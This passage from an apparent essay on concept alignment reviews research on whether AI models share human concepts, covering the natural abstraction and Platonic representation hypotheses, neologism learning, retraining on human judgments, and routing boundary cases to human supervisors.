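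A claim that a model uses "human concepts" is incomplete unless it specifies which people's concepts. GPT-4o, for example, tended to follow the English convention for *in front* and *behind* even when researchers asked in Hausa. A developer who tested it only in English would have had no reason to expect this. Specifying the language may not be enough either, since speakers of one language can differ over whether green and blue are separate categories.

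### Must concepts match before values can?

*Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) argues that people cannot align an AI system's values with their own until the system understands the world through the same concepts. One of its examples is a young child who thinks a tall, thin glass holds more juice than a short, wide one with the same amount. A child and an adult may both want equal shares and still disagree about whether the shares are equal.

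They also argue that fluent language is poor evidence of shared concepts. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine imagined a linguist who hears a speaker say "gavagai" while pointing at a rabbit. The word might mean a rabbit or a rabbit's undetached parts, and pointing at more rabbits would not show which. In a more ordinary case, an image classifier learned to apply the label "wolf" to the snow behind the wolves. Its answers looked right as long as wolves and snow appeared together.

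In an earlier paper, *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) simulated how such a mismatch can lead a machine to misread what someone wants. They used inverse reinforcement learning, in which an observer infers a person's goals from their actions. In their illustration, Alice prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant, but the only way to the bakery is through a building that she doesn't realize is unlocked, so she goes to the restaurant. An observer who assumes she knows every route will conclude she prefers fast food.

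A made-up calculation shows how large the error can be. Suppose the observer watches Alice in three neighborhoods, and she can reach the bakery without a shortcut in only one of them. She goes to the bakery there and to the restaurant in the other two. Assume that 90% of the time, people go to their favorite of the places they think they can reach, and that before the observer watches Alice, she is equally likely to prefer the bakery or the restaurant.

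If the observer assumes that Alice knows the shortcuts, the probability of her three choices is 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.009 if she prefers the bakery and 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081 if she prefers the restaurant. The observer will be 90% confident that she prefers the restaurant. If she doesn't know the shortcuts, she had no choice in two neighborhoods, so the probability of her choices is 0.9 if she prefers the bakery and 0.1 if she prefers the restaurant. An observer who thinks she is equally likely to know the shortcuts or not will be about 83% confident that she prefers the bakery.

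The maze simulation gave a similar result. In the hardest case, the standard method inferred the wrong preference with high confidence, while the method that also accounted for the person's view of the maze inferred the right one. Of 100 people who watched the same routes, 70% inferred the right preference in that case, and at least 98% did in the other three.

Rane and colleagues also give an upper limit on how much worse an observer's resulting behavior can be if it ignores the person's view:

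gap ≤ mismatch × γR / (1 − γ)²

R is the largest reward in a single step, γ is the weight given to each step relative to the one before, and the mismatch measures how differently the person and the observer expect actions to turn out. With R = 1 and a mismatch of 0.02, the upper limit on the loss is 1.8 when γ is 0.9 and 198 when γ is 0.99. A small misunderstanding could therefore matter much more in long-term plans, although the limit doesn't show that losses of that size occur.

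The experiment is weaker evidence about categories than about knowledge, because Alice has the concept of an unlocked building but doesn't know that this building is unlocked. The researchers also gave the successful method the two possible views of the maze in advance, and they acknowledge that such a simple model would not be enough in real settings.

Their results suggest that a system may need to represent its supervisors' concepts accurately, but need not use them for its own purposes. The successful observer kept its own map of the maze and worked out what Alice's left out. Similarly, Model C and speakers of A divide the hues in different ways, yet the model's reports can be translated into A without losing information.

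### New words for machine concepts

*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) starts from the premise that people and machines have different concepts, even where the concepts look alike. Researchers found a unit in a language model whose activity correlated fairly well with whether a text was positive or negative, and called it the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim would give the unit's concept a new name, such as sentiment with a subscript M for "machine". A familiar name makes it easier for researchers to see the human concept they hoped to find, so the new name serves as a reminder to look for differences.

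They also describe how to teach a model a new word by adding it to the model's vocabulary and training only the numbers that represent it. In one test, the word stood for answers that a Gemma model rated highly. Gemma gave its answers an average score of 3.8 out of 5 when asked for extremely good ones in this sense, and 3.2 when asked for the opposite. One request for the opposite produced a refusal, and Gemma often rated refusals lowest, so the word revealed something about how the model judged quality.

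A model can also describe a word it has learned this way. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) trained words for seven concepts, such as flattery and short answers, in the small model Gemma 3 4B. They asked the model what each word meant, then put its description into a prompt in place of the word. An accurate description should change the model's answers in the same way as the word itself.

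On average, the new words produced 92% of the intended change, the longer descriptions 83%, and the best one-word synonyms 39%. But for one new word, which made the model use "like" more often, the description produced only 32% of the change, while the word itself produced all of it.

Gemma offered *lack* as a synonym for a new word that meant a single-sentence answer. When Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues asked Gemma for "a lack answer", its average answer fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's median answer from 37 sentences to 4, though nobody had taught Gemini the new word. No person would guess why *lack* has this effect, and the researchers call such words machine-only synonyms.

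Their test measures whether a description works on a model, not whether a supervisor would understand it. *Lack* works on the model, but a supervisor would struggle to understand it. For oversight, a person should also read the description and predict which new cases the model will count as examples. If those predictions fail mainly near the category's boundary, the description conveys the typical cases but little about where the boundary lies.

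Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim accept that people may be able to describe any machine concept in existing words, but they argue for new ones because long descriptions are hard to use and to combine with other words. A more serious problem with new words is that people must still learn where they apply. If a supervisor learns a word for B's first category from hues 1, 2 and 3, they may assume that it stops at hue 4. A new word keeps them from assuming they already know the concept, but they need examples on both sides of the boundary to learn it.

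### Will concepts converge on their own?

Supervisors would need fewer new words if advanced models came to share human concepts without special training. Huh, Cheung and colleagues propose in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) that networks trained on different data, including images and text, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The related natural abstraction hypothesis, as Wentworth explains it in *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis* (2021), is that most high-level human concepts summarize the information about one part of the world that is relevant to other parts. The temperature of a gas is such a summary, because we can usually predict the gas's effects on its surroundings without knowing the position of every molecule.

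If this is right, many kinds of mind should find the same summaries useful. *What is the natural abstractions hypothesis* points out that there would then be no fundamental barrier to interpreting even a superintelligent system.

Some evidence suggests that human and machine concepts converge. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that probes recovered many human chess concepts from AlphaZero, a program that learned by playing against itself, without human games. Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, found that vision networks with very different designs share a set of dimensions, and that these dimensions match human brain activity best. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim reply that human and machine concepts may have grown more alike while machines were approaching human ability, but should become less alike as machines surpass it.

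### When translation is guaranteed

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) prove that one agent's concepts are certain to translate into another's if two conditions hold and both agents make the same predictions about what they observe. Two patches of paint on the same bicycle can illustrate the conditions.

A concept is redundant if either patch alone is enough to determine it. Language A's color category for the bicycle is redundant because anyone who sees either patch can name the color. A concept mediates between the patches if, once you know it, seeing one patch doesn't help you predict the other, as with the bicycle's exact hue. Wentworth and Lorell prove that a mediating concept always determines a redundant one, so a model that tracks exact hue has enough information to name the bicycle's color in any language.

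B's categories do not mediate, because if you know only that the bicycle's hue is in 1–5, looking at one patch still tells you which of the five hues the other will be. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that B's reports will translate, and for hue 5 they don't. When its conditions hold only approximately, the theorem limits how much uncertainty remains about one concept once you know the other. That remaining uncertainty is the same conditional entropy that distinguishes C's harmless split from B's moved boundary.

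A's own categories don't mediate either, so the theorem gives no reason to expect other minds to arrive at them. It does suggest that if a model's reports use the wrong boundary, a supervisor should check whether its inner layers still distinguish the hues. If they do, a probe trained on examples near A's boundary could recover A's categories.

A commenter on *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis* made a related objection, pointing out that human languages and cultures form different abstractions even though human brains are nearly identical, and citing the color blue. Wentworth replied that people may lack a concept or use a finer version of it, but that natural abstractions are roughly discrete, so two of them are never arbitrarily close together.

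This reply works for the Russian division of blue, which is finer than the English one, but not for a boundary that shifts by one hue. Hue is continuous, so the boundary could shift by any amount. Wentworth could answer that exact hue is the natural abstraction and color words are not. That would preserve the hypothesis, but supervisors would still be using words without naturally fixed boundaries.

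### Recent tests of convergence

In 2026, two groups re-examined the evidence that Huh and colleagues had used. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić found that common measures give larger networks higher similarity scores by chance. One reason is that researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the best match. Two networks with 12 layers each have 144 pairs of layers, while two with 48 have 2,304, and the highest of 2,304 chance scores will usually be higher than the highest of 144.

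To correct for this, the researchers shuffled which items corresponded in the two networks and repeated the whole search, including the choice of the best pair. Most of the apparent convergence in overall structure then disappeared. Networks still agreed on which items were nearest neighbors, but not on how far apart they were. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) cautions that this contrast is hard to interpret because the measures differ in what they compare as well as in scale.

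In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) question whether vision and language models agree in detail even about which items are neighbors. The original test used 1,024 pairs of images and captions. For each pair, it compared the ten most similar images according to a vision network with the ten most similar captions according to a language model. The two lists overlapped by 13.5%, compared with about 1% expected by chance. When the researchers searched 15 million pairs instead, the overlap fell to 0.8%. That was still far above chance, because the overlap expected by chance had also fallen, but identical representations would still have overlapped completely.

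Suppose a vision network is given a photograph of a car, a language model is given its caption, and each picks the closest match from a collection. If the collection is small, both may pick the only other car, but in a large one the vision network may pick a car in the same pose while the language model picks a caption about the same make. Koepke and colleagues conclude that image and text models share broad categories but organize the details within them differently. Richer captions did not close the gap, and pairs of models trained on the same kind of data continued to agree as the collection grew.

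These experiments compared models with one another rather than with people, but they still weaken the case for relying on convergence in oversight. Items on either side of a boundary are often close neighbors, so agreement about broad categories is weak evidence of where the boundary falls.

Even if a model's categories had the same structure as those of a human language, they could mean different things. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that similar internal structure is not enough to show that models represent the same things. Speakers of English and Hausa, for example, can divide space identically and still mean opposite regions by *in front*. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that networks' representations align but rejects the claim that they are converging on reality.

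### Four remedies and their costs

Supervisors who find a mismatch can change the labels, the model, their own understanding or the division of work. The table compares these options.

| Remedy | Mismatch it suits | What it may leave unfixed | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translate the labels | The model splits a human category | Moved boundaries | Labeled examples near each boundary |
| Retrain on human judgments | The model groups things unlike people | Fine distinctions and differences between communities | Human judgments and further training |
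| Teach people the machine's concept | The model has a useful concept that people lack | Uncertainty about where the concept stops | Experts' time |
| Send boundary cases to people | The boundary is slightly misplaced or people disagree about it | Errors the model makes confidently | Continuing human work |

Muttenthaler and colleagues adjusted a large image model to predict people's odd-one-out choices. They used the adjusted model to produce similar judgments about a much larger set of photographs, then trained other models to match those judgments. To test the results, they collected new judgments from 473 people at three levels of detail.

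| Kind of judgment | Models before | Models after | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between broad categories | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| Within one category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| At class boundaries | 70–94% | Up to 93% | 89% |

A retrained model can score higher than the rate at which people agree with each other, because the majority's choice counts as the correct answer. Retraining most improved how models grouped things into broad categories. For example, one model had placed lizards near some plants and fruits with similar colors, textures or backgrounds, but after retraining it placed lizards with other animals.

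Retraining raised a captioning model's agreement with human choices at class boundaries from 70% to about 93%, but the best classifiers had little room to improve. People agreed with each other on 89% of these choices, so most were probably clear cases, unlike a shade of turquoise that English speakers disagree about. The retrained models may also copy the errors of their teacher model, which matched 61.7% of the original human choices, below the estimated maximum of 66.7%. Muttenthaler and colleagues acknowledge that concepts may vary between cultures, so retraining on one community's judgments could make a model less suitable for another.

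Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to teach chess grandmasters ideas that only AlphaZero had (*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, 2025). They looked for patterns in AlphaZero's internal activity that distinguished the moves it chose from worse alternatives. They kept a pattern only if it helped a weaker version of AlphaZero improve and fitted AlphaZero's games better than human ones. Fewer than 2% of the candidates passed both tests.

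Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, attempted chess puzzles based on these concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then attempted new puzzles. They solved 13 of 52 puzzles before studying the solutions and 24 of 51 after. They improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, did no better on 3 and got worse on 2.

This is encouraging, but the study had no comparison group of grandmasters who studied other AlphaZero games. As the researchers note, the lesson may simply have prompted players to look for stranger moves. Every puzzle was also an example of a concept, so the study did not test whether players knew when a concept didn't apply. Schut and colleagues admit that it is not immediately clear what two puzzles from the same concept have in common. A supervisor would need to know this to predict when the machine will use the concept.

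**Sending boundary cases to people.** The simplest rule is for a model to refer a case to a person when its confidence is low. B's confidence is presumably lowest beside its own boundaries, between hues 5 and 6 and between hues 8 and 1. Referring those four hues would catch B's mistake, but the person would have to review half of all cases to correct one in eight.

The rule fails when a model's boundary is further from A's. A model that divides the hues into 1–6 and 7–8 gets hues 5 and 6 wrong. Its confidence is lowest for hues 6, 7, 8 and 1, so a person reviews hue 6, but the model mislabels hue 5 with high confidence. Supervisors could catch both errors by also reviewing the hues beside A's boundaries (4, 5, 8 and 1), but a person would then handle six of the eight hues.

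Retraining may make this remedy easier to apply by making models unsure in the same cases as people. Muttenthaler and colleagues compared models' uncertainty with how long people took to answer, which is a rough sign of human uncertainty. For judgments between broad categories, the correlation was at most 0.18 before retraining and about 0.5 afterwards. A correlation of 0.5 would still leave many cases in which a model is confident and people hesitate. People also disagree about some cases, so important ones may need several reviewers.

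### From colors to harm and honesty

The color experiments show that some models name typical colors much better than others, and that training can change how a network groups shades. They don't show how often models misplace the boundaries of *harm* or *honesty*, and a model's score on color chips can't show whether that model has done so. The arithmetic of model B still applies to any concept, because a misplaced boundary causes more errors when more inputs fall near it.

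Moral concepts may be harder for a model to match than color categories. Color has measured distances and a warm-cool division that follows a signal from the eye, and harm has no obvious counterpart to either. Another commenter on *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis* thought a machine was more likely to arrive independently at the concept of a tree than at that of justice, which depends partly on human instincts and history. But people write much more about whether a misleading statement counts as a lie than about where green ends, so text may teach a model more about the boundaries of honesty than about those of green.

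A tester could study honesty directly with graded cases. Suppose someone selling a used car says only true things but leaves out a defect. The defect could range from a small scratch to failing brakes, while the rest of the story stays the same. People from several communities would judge whether the seller was dishonest in each version, and the tester would record how much they disagreed before asking the model the same question.

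The tester could then repeat the experiment using only minor defects. If the boundary moved, the model might be judging each case against the others it had just seen, as people did when they sorted colors with two sabers. The same stories could also show where a deception probe puts its boundary, which training on clear lies and clear truths would not determine.
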